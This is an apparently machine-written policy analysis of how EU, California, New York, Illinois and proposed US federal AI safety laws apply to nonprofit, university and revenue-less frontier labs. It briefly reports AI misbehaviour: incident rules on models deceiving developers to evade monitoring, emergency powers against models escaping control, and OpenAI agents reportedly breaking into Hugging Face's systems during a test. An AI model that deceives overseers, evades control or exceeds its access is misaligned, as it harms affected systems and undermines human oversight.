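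The AI Office first used its investigative powers within the month, when it sent letters requesting information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the letters to 24 August and gives their title as "Simple request for information". Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. It reports that some letters concerned safety and security, and that others went to more than 30 AI companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

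It isn't publicly known whether any recipient was a noncommercial developer. The Commission had not disclosed the list when *More than 30 AI companies were covered* appeared, and both accounts call the recipients companies. But an open nonprofit that counts as a provider can't assume it is safe, because the open-source exemption doesn't remove the duty to publish the summaries that were missing.

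Some open developers met that duty early. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported in January 2026 that Hugging Face had already published detailed summaries, while leading commercial developers had given only broad descriptions. Hugging Face is a company, so the comparison is better evidence about openness than about nonprofit status.

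## California's vetoed bill and the state laws that followed

The EU's law requires little of a lab that doesn't make its models available to others. In August 2024, two months after the EU signed its law, California's legislature passed a bill that would have imposed requirements on such a lab before its first large training run. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that apply to nonprofits as well as companies, but nearly all of the demanding requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

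### The two tests in SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener wrote the vetoed bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). It would have imposed obligations on a developer only if training its model took more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's order, and the computing cost more than $100 million.

The bill measured cost at the average market price of cloud computing when training began, whatever the developer paid. A lab that trained on a public supercomputer or with donated cloud credits would have had to count that computing time at that price, so it could not have stayed under the spending threshold just because it paid little or nothing.

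The cost test would also have narrowed the bill's coverage as computing got cheaper. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the rate assumed earlier for a leading chip of 2023, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. The bill would have covered that run if chips rented for $2 an hour, for a total of about $139 million, but not at $1.40 an hour, when the total would be about $97 million and below the $100 million threshold. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but the cost threshold would only have risen with inflation.

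A developer was any "person" who trained such a model. The definition included individuals, companies, corporations, associations and "any other nongovernmental organization", so it clearly covered charities and private universities. Its coverage of public universities was less clear. The word "other" suggests that everyone on the list is nongovernmental, so the University of California might have argued that it was not covered. But the university is legally a corporation, and the list includes corporations.

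The bill had no research exemption. Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and publish a safety plan, with redactions if necessary. Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer would have had further duties, including assessing whether the model could cause a catastrophe. The pre-training duties would have applied to Safe Superintelligence for any model that met both tests, even one it never released.

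SB 1047 would have imposed much heavier duties than Biden's reporting requirement, though it did not require a licence. From 2026, developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage.

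If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought up to 10% of the market value of the training computation, and up to 30% for later violations. For a $100 million run, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. A charity that trained on donated machines would have faced penalties calculated the same way, even though it had not paid for the computation.

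### Published weights and altered copies

Open developers had feared that the shutdown duty in earlier drafts would extend to copies on other people's computers. Legislators amended the bill, and the version they passed defined a full shutdown as stopping the training run, the model and any altered versions, but only those "controlled by" the developer. The amendment made it possible for an open lab to comply by switching off its own machines, but the duty would have offered no protection against a model whose weights were already public.

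Someone who altered a covered model would have become its new developer only after using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million of computing. The further training described earlier, on 10 billion tokens, would have used one ten-thousandth of that number of operations. A lab like LawZero that adapts other people's models would therefore have been unlikely to count as their developer.

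Below that level, the original developer was meant to remain responsible, and its duties extended to "derivatives" of its model. The bill's wording appears to contain a mistake, because it counts a copy that someone has trained further as a derivative only if the further training cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it leaves out the cheap alterations that are most common. The original developer's safety plan still had to explain how its tests dealt with such alterations, including the removal of safeguards.

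An open lab would have struggled most with the duty of reasonable care. Before publishing a model, it would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause critical harm or materially enable someone else to cause it. Because the lab could not monitor users after release, it would have had to show beforehand that the model was safe even if others removed its safeguards. Courts would have compared its precautions with those of developers of similarly powerful models, which might have counted against publishing weights if most of those developers kept theirs private.

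The bill would have given open developers a say in its compute threshold. A nine-member board, with one seat for the open-source community and two for academics, would have approved any changes to the threshold.

### Objections to the bill

OpenAI opposed SB 1047. In an August 2024 letter to Wiener, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government, not California, should regulate frontier AI. Wiener answered that Kwon's letter criticised none of the bill's provisions, and that leaving the state would not help a company that still did business there. In his lawsuit, Musk accuses OpenAI of helping to defeat the bill.

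Anthropic accepted that a state law could cover it but objected to how the bill would be enforced. In July it offered to support the bill if legislators amended it to punish developers whose carelessness led to a catastrophe, instead of policing safety practices before any harm. Legislators adopted some of its suggestions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. Musk, whose company xAI was building large models, posted that California should probably pass the bill.

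Academics disagreed about the bill. Bengio, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig signed a letter in favour. Bengio supported these rules, which had no nonprofit exemption, about ten months before he launched his own nonprofit lab. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued against the bill in *Fortune*. She thought that making the original developer answer for other people's misuse would discourage companies from sharing models and so hurt the university researchers who depend on them. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face also wrote to legislators that month with concerns about the effect on open source.

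Li and the open groups worried about liability for what others do with a model. As with the 2023 licensing proposals, it would have hurt them more if companies stopped publishing weights than if they had to meet the requirements themselves, so an exemption for nonprofit developers would have done little for them. Under the final text, a developer who had taken reasonable care would not have broken the law merely because someone misused its model, which addressed part of this concern. But nobody knew what reasonable care required for a release that can't be reversed, and a cautious company lawyer might have advised against publishing.

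### From liability to transparency

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. According to the news report *California is trying to regulate its AI giants*, he considered it too stringent and one-size-fits-all. In his veto message, he wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill's rules did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

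These reasons have opposite consequences for nonprofits. A law based on the setting in which a model is used would exempt most research labs, while one that covered small, specialised models would reach many more of them, including university groups that train models on biological data, as the lower threshold in Biden's order did.

Newsom then asked a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, for an alternative. Li was one of its three leaders, and Bengio reviewed a draft of its report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published in June, recommended more transparency and independent scrutiny. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that the main state bills of that year, in California, New York and Michigan, all dropped SB 1047's liability for developers. Newsom signed one of them, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), exactly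 a year after his veto.

New York's law moved in the same direction after the legislature passed it. The June 2025 version would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing with legislators on changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that removed the ban on release and brought the law close to California's.

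The amendments also changed which labs face the heavier duties. The original version applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing, while the final one uses revenue, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A lab with rich investors but no customers therefore no longer meets the threshold, though it could have under the original version. The amended law also helps smaller labs by no longer covering "distilled" models, which are trained to imitate larger ones.

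### What the three laws require

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and none exempts charities. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, define a person in nearly the same way as SB 1047, including "any other nongovernmental organization". In California, a frontier developer is "anyone" who has trained a frontier model or started to, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

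| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety plans and audits from 2028 |
| Every frontier developer | Short report at each release; incident reports, normally within 15 days; no misleading claims about catastrophic risk; protection for whistleblowers | Short report at each release; incident reports, normally within 72 hours; no misleading claims about catastrophic risk | As in New York, plus protection for whistleblowers |
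| Only above $500 million in revenue | Published safety plan; summaries of risk assessments, including for internal use | As in California, plus registration and a share of the regulator's costs | As in New York, plus an annual independent audit |
| Fines for breaking these duties | Large developers only | Large developers only | Large developers only |
| Exemption for accredited universities | No | Yes, for academic research at universities in the state | No |
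| Exemption for independent nonprofit institutes | No | No, apart from one state-backed consortium | No |

The short report would be easy for an open lab to write. It has to give the developer's website and contact details, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. New York and Illinois accept this information in a model card, a description of the model that labs like Ai2 already publish. No state requires a small developer to test the model first.

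The report is due when a developer deploys the model, and the states' wording on this is less favourable to open labs than the EU's. In New York and Illinois, deploying means making the model available to a third party for use, copying or modification, whether or not the activity is commercial, so a free download counts. Both states exclude sharing a model mainly so that others can develop or evaluate it, and Illinois adds "researching" to those purposes. If LawZero gave a frontier model only to safety researchers, it probably wouldn't have to publish a report in Illinois.

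Incident reporting also covers internal models. Developers must report when a model deceives them to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A lab with no products could easily be the first to see this. The duty is less useful for models with published weights, because nobody can gain unauthorised access to weights that anyone may download, and a lab may never hear what happens to the copies. In Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period begins only when the lab learns facts that give it reason to believe an incident has occurred.

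Enforcement against small developers is weak, so the state laws would depend mainly on a small nonprofit's willingness to comply. New York and Illinois allow civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only against *large* frontier developers. A nonprofit below $500 million that failed to report an incident would break the law without facing these fines. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's Department of Financial Services has broad powers to make and enforce rules, so the department may find other ways to act.

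The vetoed bill and the enacted laws differ most for a company like Safe Superintelligence. SB 1047 would have required it to have a safety plan, a shutdown capability and yearly audits for a large enough model. Under the enacted laws, if its revenue is below $500 million and it releases nothing, it has to report incidents, avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk and, in two states, protect whistleblowers. The rule on misleading statements is relevant to a lab that promises to keep safety ahead of capabilities, but it excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

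Labs that build on other people's models face a smaller uncertainty. The definition of a frontier model counts the original training run plus any later training. A small group that trained someone else's frontier model a little further could therefore end up with a model above 10^26 operations, even though others had done almost all of the computation. New York's law avoids this by counting the computing that "the person has used, or intends to use". Illinois's definition of a developer is shorter and less clear, but a court would probably read it the same way. If the court did not, the group would owe only the light duties unless it also had large revenues.

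OpenAI found the later laws much easier to accept. It endorsed Illinois's bill as one of the country's strongest frontier safety laws, Mondaq reports, and released a governance framework designed to match the three states' requirements. The Illinois law requires an annual audit similar to the one in SB 1047 but doesn't ban unreasonably risky releases. With three states in rough agreement, OpenAI also had less reason to fear conflicting state rules, although Congress could still override the state laws.

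### Universities and independent institutes

New York exempts "accredited colleges and universities in New York State" to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a state-backed consortium that gives New York universities shared computing power. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that California has no such exemption, and Illinois's text has none either.

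The exemption is narrow in three ways. It protects academic research, so a university that turned its model into a commercial service might lose it. It covers Columbia but not Stanford, even though New York's law applies to any frontier model operating partly in the state. It also excludes independent institutes, so a Manhattan charity that published the same research and released the same weights as a Columbia laboratory would have duties that the laboratory would not.

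It's hard to justify this distinction by risk. Universities have ethics boards, accreditors and permanent administrations, which many charities lack, but none of these exists to check whether a language model can help someone build a weapon. New York's legislators more likely wanted to protect the state's own universities and a computing project the state was paying for. An exemption for noncommercial research by any nonprofit would have been fairer, though it would also have had to deal with structures like OpenAI's.

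Public universities in all three states may be exempt for another reason. The definition of a person ends with "nongovernmental" organisations, so a state university in Illinois could make the argument described earlier for the University of California. Northwestern and the University of Chicago could not, because they are private.

### Whether gifts count as revenue

The heavier duties apply to a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had "annual gross revenues" above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The New York and Illinois definitions leave that term undefined. A company's gross revenues are mainly sales, but a charity may be funded entirely by gifts and grants.

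Donations probably count as revenue under these laws, which use the word without limiting it to sales. American accounting standards treat donations as revenue, and the tax return that charities file each year includes contributions and grants in total revenue. A lawyer could still argue that a revenue test in a business statute is meant to identify developers with large commercial operations, and no court has settled the question.

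Accounting rules could also classify developers in odd ways. A charity generally records an unconditional pledge as revenue in the year the donor makes it, even if the money arrives over several years. A pledge of $600 million over five years could therefore make a nonprofit a large developer for just one year. Money that investors pay for shares is not revenue, so Safe Superintelligence could raise $8 billion that way and stay below the threshold, while a charity that received $800 million in gifts might exceed it.

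For now, gifts matter less than the other income of large institutions. The test counts the whole organisation's revenue, not only what it earns from AI. Stanford, Northwestern and the University of Chicago each take in well over $500 million a year from tuition, research grants, medical care and endowments. If one of them trained a frontier model, it would immediately become a large developer and have to publish a safety plan and, under Illinois law, pay for an annual audit. New York's university exemption therefore matters, because without it Columbia would owe the full set of duties and not just the short report.

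The states have ways to clarify this. New York's regulator can issue rules, and California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature annually on whether to update the definitions, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A sensible rule would specify whether grants, donated computing and multi-year pledges count, and would limit the assessment to the part of a university that develops AI.

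### How far nonprofit models are from 10^26

These questions remain hypothetical because the best-known nonprofit and university models are far below the threshold. Apertus's main training run used about a fifteenth of that amount. Ai2's OLMo 2, in its largest version, has 32 billion parameters and trained on about 6 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb gives:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 operations

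This is slightly more than 1% of the threshold.

SB 1047 would also have excluded these models because they cost too little to train. At $2 per chip-hour and the speed assumed above, the computing for Apertus would have been worth about $9 million, less than a tenth of the bill's $100 million threshold.

Nonprofits may not stay this far below the threshold of 10^26 operations. The largest training runs by public or nonprofit groups grew more than a hundredfold between EleutherAI's 20-billion-parameter model in February 2022 and Apertus in September 2025, or about 3.7 times a year. If that pace continued, one of these groups would pass the threshold around autumn 2027. However, two models from unrelated groups are weak evidence of a trend, and Ai2's loss of senior staff and funding for large models suggests that growth could slow. A run at the threshold would also cost about $139 million on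 the assumptions used above, more than half of the 300 million Canadian dollars that governments have committed to LawZero.

Mondaq reports that only a handful of models exceed the threshold today, but that analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Some of the companies that develop these models will probably have little revenue and owe only the light duties. If these companies publish their models' weights, nonprofits will be able to study and adapt frontier models long before they can afford to train one.

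## The federal bills of 2026 and their revenue and spending tests

A lab with rich investors and no customers escapes the heavier duties in all three state laws, because those laws measure only revenue. In 2026, members of Congress and the AI company Anthropic each drafted national rules that also measure spending. The congressional bill would impose the heavier duties only on developers that exceed both the revenue and spending thresholds, while Anthropic's proposal would impose them on developers that exceed either one.

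The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) came out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the two then divided the draft among House committees, and the safety rules went into a separate bill. They introduced that bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test.

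### Whom the FRONTIER Act covers

The bill applies to any "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It doesn't define "entity", and it has no exemption for charities, universities or research. State universities would have less room to argue that they are exempt than under the state laws, because the bill's test for coverage doesn't include the word "nongovernmental". A lab that sells nothing might claim that it isn't in commerce, but the claim would probably fail if the lab bought chips or rented computers from another state.

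The duties depend on size. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Report at each release; incident reports within 72 hours; obey emergency orders |
| Large | More than $50 million | *and* at least $1 billion | Published safety plan; yearly audit; regular summaries of risks from internal use; registration and a fee |
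| Very large | More than $5 billion | *and* at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by an outside organisation that the government has licensed |

A threshold of $50 million over three years averages less than $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of California's. Whether a lab is covered would therefore depend mostly on the spending test. The bill counts amounts "paid or incurred" for developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI. A lab that trains on a free public supercomputer pays nothing for the computing and could probably leave it out, whereas California's vetoed bill would have counted it at market price. A charity that records donated computing as an expense would have a weaker case for leaving it out, since officials could argue that it had incurred the cost.

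The bill doesn't define gross revenue, so, as with the state laws, it is unclear whether gifts count. It is also unclear whether interest counts. A startup that kept its investors' money in the bank at 4% would earn $50 million in interest over three years on an average balance of about $420 million. Companies usually report interest separately from revenue, but a regulator seeking to cover a rich lab without customers could argue for counting it.

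Both figures include a developer's affiliates, which matters when a charity owns a company. But the definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary", so read literally, it leaves out a company that a charity controls directly. The charity could train the models while its subsidiary made the sales, and neither would exceed both thresholds. This looks like a drafting slip that would be easy to correct.

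A new under secretary of commerce for AI security could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The under secretary is supposed to set them to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, accounting for advances in efficiency. But greater efficiency lets a lab build an equally capable model with less computation, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold. If a university learned to train a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, only Congress could bring it under the law.

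### What a small open lab would owe

The report at each release resembles those in the state laws. It also has to list any catastrophic risk assessments the lab carried out under its safety plan, with the results. Only large developers need a safety plan, so a small lab that never tested its model could apparently leave that part empty.

A lab that first offers a model through a website and later publishes the weights may have to file a second report, because the release counts as a "substantial modification" if it calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The under secretary would write more detailed criteria. Ordinary duties under the bill are still quite compatible with open publication. The lab would not need permission to publish, and sharing a model mainly so that others can evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. Even large developers' safety plans have to cover security only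 for "nonpublic" weights.

Unlike the state laws, the FRONTIER Act allows fines for small developers as well as large ones. The fines can reach $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A charity that posted its release report a month late could in theory owe $30 million.

### Emergency orders

The bill's strongest power also applies to labs of every size. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a lab's development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model helping with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human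 oversight, or evading control.

This power would cover unreleased work at a lab like Safe Superintelligence if the lab had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. The EU's law hardly regulates such work.

The secretary could begin with a provisional order, normally after giving the lab notice and a chance to fix the problem. The lab would have ten days to request a hearing, where the secretary would have to support the order with evidence. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day, and people who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

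Officials would first need to know that the model exists. Only large developers have to register, and the bill doesn't require anyone to announce a training run before it starts. The government might learn of a small lab's frontier model only from a release report, an incident report or a tip from an employee. Members of the public may also report incidents confidentially.

An emergency order would do much less about weights that a lab had already published. It would automatically cover modified versions of the model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who know of the order and act together with them. A stranger who had downloaded the weights and ran them alone would not be bound. A website that kept distributing the weights after officials had notified it might be, if a court thought it was acting in concert with the lab.

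### What "and" and "or" do to a lab without sales

Anthropic published its own plan, the Advanced AI Framework, in June 2026 and later turned it into a draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework applies to a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue is above $500 million or its yearly AI research spending is above $1 billion.

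The FRONTIER Act would apply only to developers that exceed both a revenue threshold and a spending threshold, so a lab without revenue would never become a large developer under the Act, even if it spent $20 billion. If a law requires a developer to exceed only one of the two, spending alone can bring a lab under the rules before it has any customers.

The sponsors' explanation supports a spending test alone better than one combined with a revenue test. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, praised the bill for tying coverage to "substantial AI research and development investments" and so sparing smaller innovators. But a lab that spends billions isn't a small innovator just because it has no customers. The low revenue threshold reduces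 this problem, since a lab of that size would pass it soon after it began selling, but it would still leave out a lab that plans to sell nothing until it has built superintelligence.

If Congress simply replaced "and" with "or" in the FRONTIER Act, every university large enough to train a frontier model would become a large developer, however little it spent on AI, because all such universities take in more than $50 million over three years. Anthropic's proposal avoids this by counting only revenue from AI.

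The FRONTIER Act's test would cover some labs that Anthropic's would not. Anthropic's spending threshold is $1 billion in one year, while the FRONTIER Act's is $1 billion over three years. A lab with $100 million in yearly sales and $400 million in yearly spending would have $300 million in sales and $1.2 billion in spending over three years. It would be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act but fall below both of Anthropic's thresholds.

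### Two invented labs

Suppose two labs have each trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Lab A is a charity that receives $600 million a year in gifts, sells $10 million of AI services and spends $500 million. Lab B is a company that has no revenue, is funded by its shareholders and spends $1.2 billion a year. Both labs spend all of this money on AI development, and the figures have stayed the same for three years.

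The FRONTIER Act adds up 36 months:

- Lab A's spending: 3 × $500 million = $1.5 billion
- Lab A's revenue with gifts: 3 × $610 million = $1.83 billion
- Lab A's revenue without gifts: 3 × $10 million = $30 million
- Lab B's spending: 3 × $1.2 billion = $3.6 billion
- Lab B's revenue: $0

California's SB 53 uses only the previous year's revenue and sets the threshold at $500 million. The table's entry for Anthropic is based on the assumption that the draft bill keeps the framework's thresholds.

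| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A, gifts counted | Large developer | Covered, through revenue | Large developer |
| Lab A, gifts not counted | Frontier developer only | Not covered | Frontier developer only |
| Lab B | Frontier developer only | Covered, through spending | Frontier developer only |

Lab A's coverage under all three depends on whether its gifts count as revenue. Counting them is hardest to justify under Anthropic's wording, because a donation isn't obviously earned from AI. If they do count, the FRONTIER Act and SB 53 would both require a published safety plan from the charity but not from the company, which spends more than twice as much.

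Small sales could change these results without making either lab's models more dangerous. Lab B would become a large developer under the FRONTIER Act if it signed one $51 million research contract, and it would remain one until that revenue dropped out of the 36-month window. Lab A would meet the revenue test even without counting its gifts if its sales rose to $17 million a year.

A lab that falls below the upper tiers of the FRONTIER Act still has to report incidents and obey emergency orders. Anthropic's framework applies only to the largest developers, so Lab A would apparently have no obligations under it if its gifts didn't count as revenue. The simplest fix to the FRONTIER Act would be to delete the revenue test for large developers. Both labs would then qualify by exceeding the $1 billion spending threshold, and nobody would have to decide whether a gift is revenue.

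### Objections to Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft covers Lab B, but that doesn't make it stricter overall. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes several days of criticism from people who work on AI safety.

The draft would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and review each developer regularly. Shakeel Hashim, writing for the publication Transformer, objected that the evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would license those that assess the largest developers. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. A nonprofit short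 of money would have as much reason as any company to choose a cheap evaluator.

Critics also thought the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block it, and no other agency could suspend it. The danger would have to be imminent, meet the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. A small lab with few lawyers might well prefer this procedure, since the government would have to prove its case before the lab had to stop work. But a few days in court could be too long if the lab planned to release open weights, because it might publish them in the meantime.

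Anthropic told lawmakers that it would rewrite the part on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". On 5 November, Baker Botts still described the bill as an early, private draft.

### Whether an open lab could have a kill switch

On the same day as the FRONTIER Act, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require certain businesses to be able to shut down powerful AI systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so after an incident.

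The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at cloud prices, which is nearly the same cost test as in California's vetoed bill. Its duties fall on whoever runs such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Neither invented lab qualifies. Lab A's gifts wouldn't count toward the $500 million, because that money has to come from the system.

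The bill also exempts anyone who runs a system, or makes it available, only for personal, academic or noncommercial use. Few such systems could earn $500 million, so the exemption would matter more if the department lowered that figure. The department has to update the bill's definitions every year, but it can't remove the exemption. A lab that published weights under a licence allowing commercial use might not qualify, while one with a research-only licence probably would. The EU's relief for open models does the opposite, favouring licences that allow commercial use over research-only ones.

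A covered business would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. A lab can do all of this on its own servers but not on downloaded copies, where it has no accounts to suspend and often doesn't know who the users are. It could build in a check that requires the lab's approval for each session, but a user could delete the check. A licence could oblige users to stop on request, and honest companies would probably obey, but the bill is mainly about other users. A lab could therefore keep these controls reliably only by not publishing the model's weights.

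In an interview reproduced in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu called open-weight models "a difficult problem" and said that the bill as written wouldn't affect them. He didn't rule out including them in some kind of alert system later. When the department revises the definitions, it would also have to consider how developers make weights available, so a future rule could try to include open labs. If the rule kept the present duties, it would in effect prohibit those labs from releasing covered models.

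Lieu's answer is right for a lab that only offers downloads, but less certain for a company that publishes a model's weights and also sells access to the model. If the company earned $500 million from the model, the bill would require it to be able to "shut down such technology", and doesn't limit this requirement to copies under the company's control. California's legislators added such a limit to SB 1047, and Congress could do the same.

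The duties also apply to operators, even if they didn't develop the model. If a cloud company earned $500 million by hosting a charity's open model, the company would need the kill switch and the charity would not. This division makes sense for open weights because a host can turn off its own copies, but it doesn't cover anyone who runs the model privately.

Lieu compares the bill to crash testing for cars and says it wouldn't slow companies' work on building models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts the government could use the power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns that companies would do the minimum the law required instead of competing on safety. That warning applies less to a lab that currently has no way to stop its system, since even the minimum would be an improvement.

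A more specific weakness is that the bill might not cover a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in that gave it much of its urgency. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the incident began inside a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The bill covers systems that a business offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. It would certainly not cover an escape from a lab that doesn't offer its models to anyone.

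### Federal preemption

The FRONTIER Act would preempt, or override, state law by barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bill would displace duties already in force, but the sponsors clearly intend it to. They argue that developers need a single national standard rather than fifty state standards.

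The override would protect any entity that builds, trains or owns an AI model, but the federal duties that would replace the state laws begin only above 10^26 operations. If a university group trained a model on virus genomes with 10^24 operations, the FRONTIER Act would impose no duties on it and would also prevent the state from requiring it to disclose tests for catastrophic risk. States could still enforce laws that don't target AI developers, such as a general biosafety law. But a governor who shared Newsom's concern about small, specialised models would have few ways to act on it.

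The effect on universities would depend on their state. Columbia would lose New York's exemption for academic research, because the federal bill has no equivalent. Stanford and Northwestern would gain, because tuition and hospital income would no longer be enough to make them large developers. To qualify, they would also have to spend $1 billion on AI in three years.

The June discussion draft would instead have overridden state laws on how developers build models, with the override lasting three years unless Congress renewed it. Roll Call (2026) reported that the idea had already brought Trahan significant pushback. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, said in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The FRONTIER Act's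 override covers fewer subjects but has no end date. The change still won over some of the draft's critics. In a statement reprinted by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of the AI auditing nonprofit AVERI welcomed the narrower preemption and called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date.

Trahan went further on 19 November, releasing an outline that would let states keep laws more protective of the public than the federal one. A state could then require a safety plan from Lab B, or set rules for models below 10^26 operations. Labs would lose the single standard that the sponsors had promised them. This would affect small labs most, because complying with each additional set of rules takes staff time.

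### Where the bills stood at the end of 2026

Neither bill had become law by the start of December. In September, Obernolte said he hoped the FRONTIER Act would get a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December as part of a larger package. But on 26 November, Broadband Breakfast reported that Trahan's outline still had no bill text and questioned whether Obernolte would support her version.

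The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on that date. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse. His influence is growing because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus in November and will control the chamber from January. He opposes barring states from setting stricter rules than federal standards, and is drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would let them do so.

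The bills also face obstacles outside the House. In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators didn't expect their own AI bills to move. President Trump had just dismissed the AI companies' calls for caution and called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

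WLRN also describes a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence permanently, including any system that could match or exceed human cognitive abilities. Such a ban would need no revenue or spending test and would end Safe Superintelligence's only project. However, WLRN describes the ban as applying to "companies", so the final wording would have to specify whether a charity could continue the same research.

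## Proposed international limits that would cover all research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has drafted an international agreement that would stop charities as well as companies from building superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes fifteen articles under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades.

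Under the agreement, each state would promise not to permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to train models above certain limits. This would cover universities, charities, companies and individuals. The limits would apply regardless of a lab's revenue, spending or legal form, and whether or not it released its models. Unauthorised training above the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a university couldn't defend itself by saying it only wanted to study language.

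### Limits on training and chips

| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No report or approval |
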